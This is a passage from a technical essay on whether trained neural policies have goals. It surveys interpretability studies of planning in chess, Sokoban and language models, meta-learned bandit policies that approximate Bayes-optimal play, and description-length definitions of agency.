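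Cruz also came closer to testing whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles in which it was split about evenly between the first moves of two lines, A and B. Patching the landing square of B's move 3 often made the network more likely to start line A, and vice versa. A network that compared the two lines would behave like this. But the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so making B's first move less likely makes A's more likely. Two separate pattern detectors, each supporting its own first move, could therefore produce the same result. Cruz concedes that these methods cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

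Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes a way to convert the activations after each layer into move probabilities, as if the network ended there. Playing strength measured this way climbs slowly to an Elo rating of about 1,100, then jumps to 2,268 over the last three layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

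The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these "forgotten" puzzles. A probe could read move 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and cutting the link in the layer-12 head still lowered the odds of the correct move. But the last layers favored safe play, and the network chose a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

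In the same study, the researchers had Leela's network evaluate the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had chosen. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher. A planner that looked one move ahead and compared these evaluations would have preferred the correct move. So in these puzzles, at least, the single pass was not choosing the move whose resulting position the network would rate highest.

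### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The evidence for comparison is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push against a wall can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The network had no search to imitate and no built-in model of the game, so it is an amortized policy but not a distilled one. The best-studied version of the network runs three layers three times before each move and keeps its activations between moves. It solved 99% of new levels at the standard difficulty.

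Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, a question similar to the one about the fast chess player. They judged planning by behavior, including whether the network benefits from extra time. When they made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its success rate on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory did not improve. The main network, trained on levels with four boxes, lost only 3.5% in performance on levels with seven.

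Extra time would not help a fixed table of reactions, but it might help a network in ways that don't involve planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a network of this type in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. For every square, they trained probes to predict the direction in which the network would next push a box off the square and the direction from which the network would next step onto it. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. Across the board, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra time.

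The researchers then tried to change the network's route in simple levels that had a short and a long way to the solution. They edited the activations to mark the short way as unused and to point toward the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the network walked the long way and solved the level in 90–99% of attempts, and pushed a box the long way in 56–81%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in about 28–34% and 4–32% of attempts, respectively.

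Bush and colleagues also saw signs of evaluation. In some levels the network first represented an appealing route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. These are individual examples, though, and they don't establish how the network rejected the first route.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on standard hard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing the plan for a single push changed the network's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any one worked without trapping the box. The edits often failed when the new push would have left a box stuck. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, which would be surprising if it were just replaying a stored sequence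 of moves.

The network also takes extra time without being forced to, sometimes walking in a circle before touching a box even though every step reduces its reward. Its plans tend to be poor when a circle begins, and they improve faster during circles than at other times. Making the network wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles, which suggests that most of them give it more time to compute.

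Taufeeque and colleagues nonetheless doubted that the network compares plans. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the waiting time a level needed did not match the number of positions a standard search algorithm would examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network uses heuristics to refine a single plan and does not search.

Several of the same researchers reached a different conclusion in a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They traced much of the planning process through the network's weights. The network stores its plans in "path channels", grids of numbers that mostly correspond to one direction of movement each. A high number on a square in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step reduced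 the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

The process works roughly as follows:

1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends these routes a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It continues straight ahead where it can and turns where it must.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets another route take over.
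4. If two routes compete for the same box, their directions suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

To test the last step, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes. The network represented both at first, then one gained a slight lead and suppressed the other within about two moves. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. Guided by their account, they also made the route-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, which allowed a network trained on 10×10 boards to solve a 40×40 level.

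Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing comparison, because the network holds rival plans and a known mechanism chooses between them. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the numbers in the path channels as a learned value function and conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

However, the value function is unusual because the path channels do not record how long a route is, even though training deducts 0.1 from the reward for every step. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes. So the network chooses partly by which route connects first, without first working out what each would score. Its activations do represent the targets, and it does reject blocked routes. Whether this counts as searching for plans that score high on an "explicitly represented" objective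 depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

Plans of this kind may not require recurrence. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a feed-forward network that plays Sokoban, and the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that such a network had a plan, which affected its moves. But the detailed account of rival routes comes from recurrent networks, which run for more steps than a single pass through Leela.

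### Planning ahead in language models

A language model runs one forward pass for each token, which is a word or part of a word. It can use the text it has written as working memory, so to show internal planning, researchers have to find signs of later words before the model writes them. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found causal evidence of such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. While writing a rhyming couplet, the model represented a word for the end of the second line before it began that line.

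Smaller models may manage without such plans. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, solved the same rhyming task by improvising. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the coming word "accountant". A model counted as planning only if it represented the later word and that representation caused what it wrote. Of five Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion weights succeeded consistently.

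*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* requires causal evidence because the word "planning" would cover too much under a looser standard. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes between information that a probe can read and places in the network where patching changes the output.

There is less evidence that models compare possible continuations. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied artificial grammars, path-finding tasks and ordinary text. How far ahead the models planned depended on the task, and they kept some information about correct continuations other than the ones they produced. A model would need to represent such alternatives to compare them, but representing them does not show that it scores them.

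### What this means for goals that require search

The game-playing studies support different parts of the case for internal search.

| Study | Future moves represented | They affect the present move | Alternatives compared by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues (Sokoban) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; benefits from extra time |
| Jenner and colleagues (chess) | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
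| Cruz (chess) | Yes, faintly up to move 7 | Yes | Two lines affect the choice; no values found |
| *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (chess) | Yes | Yes, but later layers can override them | Some evidence against |
| Bush and colleagues (Sokoban) | Yes | Yes | Suggestive examples |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 (Sokoban) | Yes | Yes | Looked for and not found |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 (Sokoban) | Yes | Yes | Rival routes compete, partly by speed |

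If having a goal requires an internal search, it is not enough for a network to represent future moves, or even to use them in choosing the present one. A chess player who has memorized an opening knows which moves come next and uses this knowledge to choose her move, but she need not compare any alternatives. Leela's network may be similar, since it has something like plans in some positions, but nobody has shown that it searches. There is much stronger evidence that the Sokoban network is an optimizer, and therefore has a goal in this demanding sense, even though its makers never gave it a search algorithm. So one cannot infer that a policy has no goal just because it is amortized.

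The chess results also make the definition awkward to apply to a whole network. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and simple heuristics may be enough in quiet ones. Even if its look-ahead is a search, the network would seem to have a goal in some positions and not in others, even within a single game. Saying that a network has a goal if it searches often enough would require choosing a threshold. The forgotten puzzles add another difficulty, because an internal search might find the winning move without determining what the network plays.

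Hubinger and colleagues were cautious about tying goals to search. They worried about systems that consistently push the world toward a harmful objective. They assumed that a system that searches would have a coherent objective, but noted that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. If search is unnecessary, a fast player that does not search internally could still consistently pursue winning.

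The thought experiment can stipulate that the fast player does no internal search. Only the planner would then have a goal under the internal-search definition. The behavioral approach of Guez and colleagues would treat the two players alike if they also responded in the same way to extra time.

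## Meta-learned policies that adapt without planning

A chess network with frozen weights will probably fall for the same trap even after losing to it a hundred times, because nothing in it changes between games. A meta-learned policy is still an amortized policy, but it can adapt because it has a memory. Training over many tasks teaches it to use what has happened so far in a task to decide what to do next.

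### Training over many tasks

The standard example is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, called arms. Each arm pays 1 or 0 with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. The player has a limited number of pulls, and each pull can earn money and gives information about that arm.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe the general training method. For bandits, it works like this:

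1. The training program draws a task. It picks a payout probability for each arm at random, say anywhere from 0 to 1, and does not show them to the network.
2. It resets the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
3. The network plays an episode of, say, 20 pulls. Before each pull it receives its last action and the resulting reward, combines them with its memory, and outputs a probability for each arm along with a new memory state.
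4. The program adjusts the weights so that choices that led to a higher total reward become more likely.
5. It draws a new task and starts again, often millions of times.

At each step the network computes

(π_t, m_t) = f_w(a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, m_{t−1}),

where π_t gives its action probabilities, m_t is its memory, a and r are the last action and reward, and w stands for the weights. After training, the engineers freeze w, and from then on only m changes. In a recurrent network, m is a fixed-size list of numbers. An attention-based network instead keeps a record of earlier steps and looks back over it.

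In this kind of training, a network that always pulls the first arm wins 10 times in 20 pulls on average, while a player who knew the payout probabilities would win about 13.3 times. To do better than 10, the network has to use its early pulls to find the better arm.

### Why the best policy is Bayes-optimal

Training looks for the weights that maximize

J(w) = Σ_θ P(θ) · E[ r_1 + … + r_T | θ, w ],

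where θ is the task and P(θ) is how often training draws it. The network never sees θ. It sees only the history h of its actions and rewards, so it has to respond in the same way to every task that could have produced h. The best response is the one that does best on average over those tasks, in the proportions in which training supplies them.

Bayes' rule gives these proportions. Suppose the first arm pays 80% of the time on half of the training machines and 20% of the time on the other half. In 1,000 episodes that begin with two pulls of this arm, both pulls will pay in about 340, of which 320 are on the 80% machines and 20 are on the 20% machines. So 94% of the episodes with this history are on the 80% machines, which matches the probability a Bayesian would assign after two wins. The network's choices don't distort the proportions, because it makes them without knowing θ.

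The best action after h is therefore

a*(h) = argmax_a E[ r_t + … + r_T | h, a ],

where the average uses the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks given h and assumes the best possible play afterwards. A policy that always chooses this action is Bayes-optimal. It explores when the information is worth more than the reward it gives up, and not otherwise.

To compute this choice, a planner would have to update its beliefs and then search through future actions, their possible results and the beliefs that would follow. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as planning over "hyper-states", which combine the state of the environment with the player's beliefs about it. Meta-training strengthens whichever response to h earned the most on average, without doing either calculation, and Bayes' rule affects the result only through how often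 each task appears. The finished network thus amortizes both the inference about the task and the planning under uncertainty.

The argument describes the best policy for a task distribution, which may not be the policy that training finds. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the optimum, and the network also needs enough memory to distinguish the histories that matter. The argument implies nothing about histories that never occur in training, since responses to them don't affect J(w). *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that maximizing average reward also makes a player indifferent to risk, so it would value a sure payout of 1 the same as a 50% chance of 2 and otherwise nothing. That paper changes the training procedure to produce risk-sensitive players.

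### A bandit worked through

Suppose a player has pulled arm A five times, winning three times and losing twice, and has never tried arm B. All payout probabilities were equally likely at the start. After k wins and l losses, the Bayesian belief about an arm is a Beta(k + 1, l + 1) distribution, and the chance that the next pull pays is

(k + 1) / (k + l + 2).

This gives 4/7, or about 0.571, for A and 1/2 for B. On the next pull alone, A is better. A planner also considers what it could learn. Write V_n for the expected winnings from n remaining pulls with the best play, and p_a for the chance that arm a pays. Then

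V_n = max_a [ p_a (1 + V_{n−1} after a win) + (1 − p_a)(V_{n−1} after a loss) ], with V_0 = 0.

With four pulls left, pulling B has an even chance of giving a reward. If it does, the estimate for B rises to 2/3, above A's, and the expected reward from the last three pulls is 2.048. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 1/3, the planner goes back to A, and the expected reward from the last three pulls is 1.714. Starting with B is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.048 + 0.5 × 1.714 = 2.381. The same calculation for A gives 2.357, so the planner gives up some immediate reward and tries B.

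| Pulls left | Expected winnings starting with A | Starting with B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.500 | A |
| 2 | 1.143 | 1.119 | A |
| 3 | 1.750 | 1.750 | Either |
| 4 | 2.357 | 2.381 | B |

A meta-learned policy that had reached the optimum would make the same choice without the table. It would have updated its memory after each of the five pulls. The memory would now hold the equivalent of three wins and two losses for A, no pulls of B, and four pulls left, and the output layer would turn this directly into a higher probability for B. A researcher could check this by training a small model to read win and loss counts from the memory states, confirming that it returns 3 and 2 for A and 0 and 0 for B, and comparing the network's preferred arm with the planner's. With two pulls left, the same counts should lead to A, so the memory must also record how many pulls are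 left.

With two arms and two possible results per pull, the planner has to search 256 sequences for four pulls and about a trillion for 20, unless it merges sequences that end in the same counts. The network does the same amount of computation per pull however long the episode is.

The example also shows why real networks may fall short. Pulling A instead of B with four pulls left lowers expected winnings by only 0.024, so training corrects this mistake only weakly. Exploration matters more when more pulls remain.

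### Tests against known optimal players

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks with known solutions. In ten, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as coin tosses. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten recurrent networks for each task. For the bandits, they compared the networks with a player that used Gittins indices, which score each arm separately for both its expected payout and the value of learning more about it. (Strictly, Gittins indices are optimal for an endless game with discounted rewards, so over 20 pulls they are a very good benchmark and not a perfect one.)

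The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal players. Training runs differed at first but converged on the same behaviour. In the examples shown, networks trained on 20 steps also handled 30. Networks given only a short window of recent steps did much worse.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the two players. They trained one translator from the network's memory states to the Bayesian player's counts and another in the opposite direction, then tested whether a translated state still produced the right output. Translation worked very well from the network to the Bayesian player but often less well in reverse, probably because the network stores more information than it needs. For a coin, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads support the same prediction, so the Bayesian player reaches the same state after both, but the network may not.

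The translator alone is weak evidence. It could often recover the bandit counts from untrained networks too, because a large random network tends to give every history its own memory state. The translated states also lead to the right choices, which is better evidence.

On harder tasks, training can fail to find the best policy. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), Kuo, Dabney and colleagues trained ordinary meta-learned policies on a wider set of problems. The networks came close to the optimum on simple bandits and on bandits whose payout rates changed over time, but failed on an "oracle" bandit with 11 arms. One of its first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The last arm, the oracle, pays at most 1, but its payout identifies the arm that pays 5, so 0.3 means arm 3. The networks learned to pull the oracle arm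 first but did not use the information consistently. Networks that Kuo and colleagues also trained to predict upcoming observations and rewards learned the optimal policy.

Training on total reward can also discourage exploration altogether. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) describes tasks where an exploratory move sacrifices immediate reward and raises the total only if good choices reliably follow it. Early in training, they don't follow reliably, so the network learns to avoid exploring and may never find the better strategy, however long training lasts.

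### From bandits to large task spaces

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, published by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team in 2023, extended the method to a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Each task has its own rules, such as two objects turning into a new one when they touch. Some rules are hidden, so the player has to experiment. The team's agent, AdA, has an attention-based memory and adapts with its weights frozen. On 1,000 new tasks drawn in the same way as the training tasks, it improved with more attempts on over 80%. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. In one of these, it tried combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently.

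Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate a learning process rather than a search. They ran an ordinary learning algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded its behaviour throughout training. They then trained the transformer to predict the next action from this record. To predict well, the transformer had to learn how behaviour improves with experience, and afterwards it could improve on new tasks with its weights frozen. A transformer trained only on records of expert play mostly failed to do this.

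Laskin and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on ten-armed bandits where the odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time, then tested them on bandits where the even-numbered arms were better 95% of the time. The network trained to maximize reward did well on the first kind of bandit and much worse on the second. The distilled learner did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, which had no built-in preference for odd arms. Some of the first network's drop in performance may be Bayes-optimal, since a player with good reason to expect the best arm to be odd should try the odd arms first.

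Prior expectations also make these policies fast. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies a meta-learned policy that often went straight back to a reward after finding it once. Standard learning algorithms did worse with the same experience because they started with no expectations about the mazes.

### In-context reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

In-context reinforcement learning means using rewards stored in memory, or in a language model's context window, to improve at a task without changing the weights. Meta-training can teach language models to do it. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The model got three attempts at each instance and earned a reward for every success, so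 an early attempt could help by revealing something useful for a later one. On two games absent from training, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind, it matched GPT-5.2 and did much better than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

It is less clear whether language models without such training learn from the rewards. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave models a numerical score after each answer and included all earlier answers and scores in the next prompt. The answers improved, and Song and colleagues concluded that the models were optimizing the score. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this by changing the scores. The models improved almost as much when the scores were random, removed, or reversed so that bad answers looked good. In a stricter test with identical earlier answers, only 14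 of 360 combinations of model and coding problem showed an improvement that depended on correct scores. Seeing earlier attempts helped, but the models often repeated them, including the bad ones. The models therefore adapted to their context without pursuing reward much. Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models, so the strongest models may behave differently.

Some frozen networks learn procedures that work far from their training tasks. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a transformer trained only on randomly generated decision problems. On a new task, crossing a small grid without falling off a cliff, it reached the goal every time, and its average number of steps was within 0.06 of the best possible, 4.50. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), policies trained on six types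 of grid-world task also improved on four new types. That paper mentions a concern that many earlier tests of this kind used tasks too similar to the training set.

### Where adaptation breaks down

AdA failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training world. A transformer in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) had only limited success on frozen-lake maps larger than those it had trained on, though it improved with experience.

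More experience can even make a network's predictions less accurate. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests a frozen network that predicts the results of actions but does not choose the actions. On new combinations of familiar mechanisms, its accuracy rose from 31.6% with no context to 69.3% with 256 examples. The researchers then added a kind of rule absent from its training, a gate that blocks sideways movement. Overall accuracy still improved with more context, but it fell in the cases where the gate should have stopped the object, and the network often predicted that the object would pass through.

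Networks adapt better when they train on a broader range of environments. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) finds that they need both varied environments and a long enough context to learn new dynamics from experience. AdA's scores also rose when its pool of training tasks grew from 200 million to 25 billion.

### Why this is a harder case than chess

If the rules of chess changed so that the checkmated player won, a chess network with frozen weights would keep checkmating its opponent, because its only input is the board, which doesn't show who wins under the new rules. A meta-learned bandit policy also receives the results of its actions. If arm A pays on one machine and arm B pays on another, the policy ends up pulling A on the first and B on the second. An observer who assumes that the policy wants payouts can predict this even on machines it hasn't encountered before, so the goal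 is a more useful explanation here than it would be for a policy that always pulls the same arm.

Cummins required a belief to be open to revision by evidence, and the counts in the bandit player's memory come close to meeting that requirement. They change with each result, and the network uses them to choose its next action. No one has shown that it needs to compare possible futures to do this. Mikulik and colleagues found something like a Bayesian's beliefs in their networks, but they did not look for an internal search.

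One can reply that a frozen bandit player is not fundamentally different from a frozen chess network. Both are fixed functions, one from histories to pulls and the other from positions to moves. Training determined in advance how the bandit player responds to losses, just as it determined how the chess network responds to a pinned knight. On this view, the bandit player seems more purposeful only because its input includes evidence about what its actions do.

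The limits of the policy's training give this reply some support. Suppose a network has learned to play optimally on machines whose payout rates never change, and it then meets one where arm A pays 30 times in a row and permanently stops paying. A Bayesian who is certain that the rates are fixed would need 30 straight losses to lower the estimate for A to 1/2, the estimate for an untried arm. The network might switch sooner to explore, but it would still waste many pulls on A. When Kuo and colleagues trained the same kind of network on machines whose rates do change, it played close to optimally on them. How readily a frozen policy gives up on an action that has stopped working therefore depends on how often that happened in training.

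## Attributing goals by description length when computing time is free

Frozen policies, with or without memory, are fixed functions from inputs to outputs. Several researchers have tried to determine whether a system has a goal from such a function alone. Most of their proposals compare the lengths of descriptions and ignore running time, so a program that would search for a thousand years scores the same as a program of equal length that answers at once.

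### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation of probabilities. An observer watches a system and weighs their two accounts of it, as a device that follows a direct rule and as an agent with a utility function. The observer doesn't know which rule or which utility function, so each account is a weighted average over many candidates, known as a mixture. For devices, the mixture is

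M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x),

where x stands for the inputs, y for the outputs, d(y | x) for the probability of those outputs under rule d, and w_d for the weight of that rule before any observation. In the most general version, w_d is 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the rule's program, so every extra bit halves the weight. The mixture for agents has the same form:

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x).

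Here π_u is the behaviour that the observer expects from something pursuing the utility function u. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

For example, if the observed behaviour has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the agent mixture and 1 in 9,000 under the device mixture, the probability that the system is an agent is 90%.

Real systems make mistakes, so the expected behaviour π_u takes one of the best actions for u with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε either, so it averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose a system with four possible moves takes the only best one 20 times in a row. The average of (1 − ε)^20 is 1/21, so with four equally likely goals the agent mixture gives this sequence a probability of at least 1/84. Random movement would produce it about once in a trillion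 attempts. The observer has to plan to find out which moves are best, but the formula doesn't count the computing time this takes.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each of the four possible goals was to reach a particular balloon. The devices were reaction rules, which determined the next move from the last move and the contents of the cell ahead. Those two inputs have 24 combinations, which allow more than 10^14 deterministic rules. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probability of the whole path, so lower is better, and a score lower by 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1.

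| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

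The slow route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because the difficulty of reaching that balloon made up for the detours. For the path that changes direction, the agent model allows an occasional change of goal. Without that allowance, the agent score was 92.1 and the device explanation scored better. Neither explanation is useful for the random path, since guessing each move at random would score 138.6.

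The wall-follower is a less convincing case. Orseau and colleagues point out that someone might say it "wants to avoid walls", but that this description loses its appeal once one notices the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". That seems correct, but the experiment never compared the two descriptions, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals.

The results also depend on how limited the devices are. A reaction rule that takes only one cell as input cannot plan a route to a distant balloon. If any program can be a device, including one with a built-in planner of c bits, the odds in favor of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1. A similar limit applies to the odds in favor of a device, because the utility function that rewards exactly a device's own moves is only slightly longer than the device itself. This second limit also includes a correction for possible mistakes,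 which grows very slowly with the length of the path.

The evidence therefore stays between two limits that depend on the programming language, however elaborate the behaviour is. These limits may be thousands of bits, so one observer could become almost certain that a system has goals while another, who measures length in a different language, could become almost certain that it doesn't. This is one reason Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes running time.

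### Three sizes for one chess player

Orseau and colleagues preferred a goal description of AlphaGo's policy network to a long list of its weights, but the network may have a shorter mechanical description than that list. AI safety researchers Michele Campolo and Steven Byrnes discussed this possibility after Campolo proposed that goals are short descriptions of policies.

Campolo starts with a policy written out as a string, with one action for every possible observation. Most such strings are lookup tables with no pattern, and no description of them is much shorter than the table. A policy that finds the way out of a maze is different. One can write it as

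π = RL(p(D)),

where D is the map of the maze, p is a short program that finds the exit on the map and assigns rewards, and RL is an ideal training procedure that turns rewards into the best policy. The same p also works for a larger maze, while a lookup table needs a new entry for every added square. If the rewards follow no pattern, p becomes about as long as the table, and then there is no goal worth naming.

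A short description isn't enough to make a policy goal-directed, since a policy that always takes the same action has a very short one. Campolo agreed that such a policy isn't goal-directed, mainly because it does nothing to ensure it can keep taking that action if something goes wrong.

Byrnes asked how the proposal would apply to a player like AlphaZero. In his example, 50,000 bytes of code train a network that takes a billion bytes to store, and the part of the code that checks for checkmate takes 100 bytes. He asked whether the complexity of the trained player is 100 bytes, 50,000 bytes or a billion bytes.

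If complexity means K, the answer is 50,000 bytes at most, as Byrnes expected. K takes into account every program that produces the player's moves, including one that spends a year training the network and then runs it on the position in front of it. This program is only slightly longer than the training code, and the year doesn't count. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the general rule:

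K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

For AlphaZero, x is the rules of the game, f is the training procedure, and c is a small constant. The training procedure can add at most its own length to K, no matter how long it runs.

This assumes that the program can repeat the training exactly. Self-play involves many random choices. If they come from a pseudorandom generator, the program only has to contain the generator and its starting number, but if they come from a physical source such as electrical noise, it has to contain a record of them. For a network trained on human games, the program also has to contain those games or a shorter way of producing them. The limit for Ruoss and colleagues' network, which learned from positions in human games, could therefore be far higher than the limit for a player trained by self-play.

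The words "at most" matter because nobody can calculate K in general. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which implies that any proof system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string's K exceeds it. The training code in Byrnes's example is 400,000 bits long, so there may be no way to prove that a much shorter program wouldn't work.

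The 100-byte check for checkmate doesn't choose moves, so it can't be the whole program for a player. A program for a perfect player might need only a couple of thousand more bytes, for the rules of chess and an exhaustive search. The trained network plays worse but may well have a higher K, because a program for it has to reproduce its particular mistakes.

Finzi and colleagues think a measure is flawed if it assigns almost no information to AlphaZero's network. They propose measuring how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. But when they estimate how much information a network holds, they also describe its training instead of storing its weights, because the size of the weights can greatly overstate the amount.

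Byrnes explained that the original question had been about the algorithm running while the player acts, which is the billion-byte network. The size of that algorithm is sensible to measure, but it isn't K, and it can differ enormously between two players that always make the same moves.

Whether a device description needs 50,000 bytes for the training code or a billion for the weights can also change the result of the agents-and-devices test. Suppose the network picks the best of 29 legal moves 63% of the time, which is how often the small Stockfish network chose its engine's top move. The nearly greedy agent model treats the other 37% as random slips. Recording the network's moves under this model takes about 2.7 bits per move, compared with 4.9 bits for random guessing. A device description that consists of the training code takes 400,000 bits at the start and then predicts every move exactly,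 including the bad ones. It becomes the shorter description after about 147,000 moves, or some 3,700 games. A device description that had to list the weights would need almost 3 billion moves to become shorter.

So an observer who ignores computing time will fairly soon classify this imperfect player as a device. The observer would do the same with an imperfect planner, such as Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, because a fairly short program also produces its mistakes. The observer can avoid this only if the agent model describes mistakes better than "some other move, at random".

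### Asking how complex a policy the goal requires

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, uses description length in nearly the opposite way. For Campolo, a short description of the policy is a sign of a goal. Kosoy looks for a goal that is easy to state but that no simple policy could achieve equally well. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which Kosoy published in 2023, tentatively defines a measure of agency:

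g(π) = sup_{U, M} [ min_{π′} K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

U is the utility function that an observer might attribute to the policy π. M is a programming language that represents the policy's beliefs, because worlds with shorter programs in M count as more probable. (This kind of prior over every world a computer could simulate is called a Solomonoff prior.) π′ ranges over all policies that achieve at least as much expected utility as π.

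To calculate g, one would choose a goal and some beliefs, find the length in bits of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π, and subtract the bits needed to state the goal and beliefs. "Sup" means repeating this for every possible goal and set of beliefs and taking the highest result. If the goal and beliefs take 1,000 bits and the simplest policy that does as well takes 50,000, then g is at least 49,000. If π pursues the goal badly, some very simple policy will match it, so the result for that goal will be low.

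The definition deals neatly with the utility function that merely rewards π for acting like π. Call this function U_π, and recall that it is about as complex as π itself. The policy π does at least as well as itself, so it is one of the candidates for π′, and the minimum cannot be higher than K(π). The result for U_π is therefore at most

K(π) − K(U_π, M) ≲ 0.

By the same reasoning, g cannot exceed K(π) by more than a constant, so a creature that only twitches gets a low score for any goal we attribute to it. Kosoy suggests reading g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

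A long description does not guarantee a high score. A random lookup table with a million entries has a very large K, but presumably no short utility function would pick it out. Kosoy conjectures that policies produced at random score, on average, no higher than the complexity of the process that produced them. Some result like this is needed, because otherwise a process as simple as tossing coins could produce policies that score as highly agentic.

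An earlier definition by Kosoy allows any prior ζ. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some ζ and U, every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior and D_KL measures how far ζ departs from it. The formula includes the D_KL term because contrived beliefs, like contrived goals, can justify any behaviour. A program that always pushes its leftmost pawn would be perfectly rational if it believed that every other move led to disaster.

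It may seem impossible for the best policy to be much more complex than its goal, since "the best policy for this goal, given these beliefs" is itself a short description. Kosoy originally thought that this made the definition useless unless computing time counted. For a finite game with known rules, the problem is real. Let c be the length of a program that searches a game exhaustively. Given the goal and the rules, this program finds a best policy, so some π′ always satisfies

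K(π′) ≤ K(U, rules) + c.

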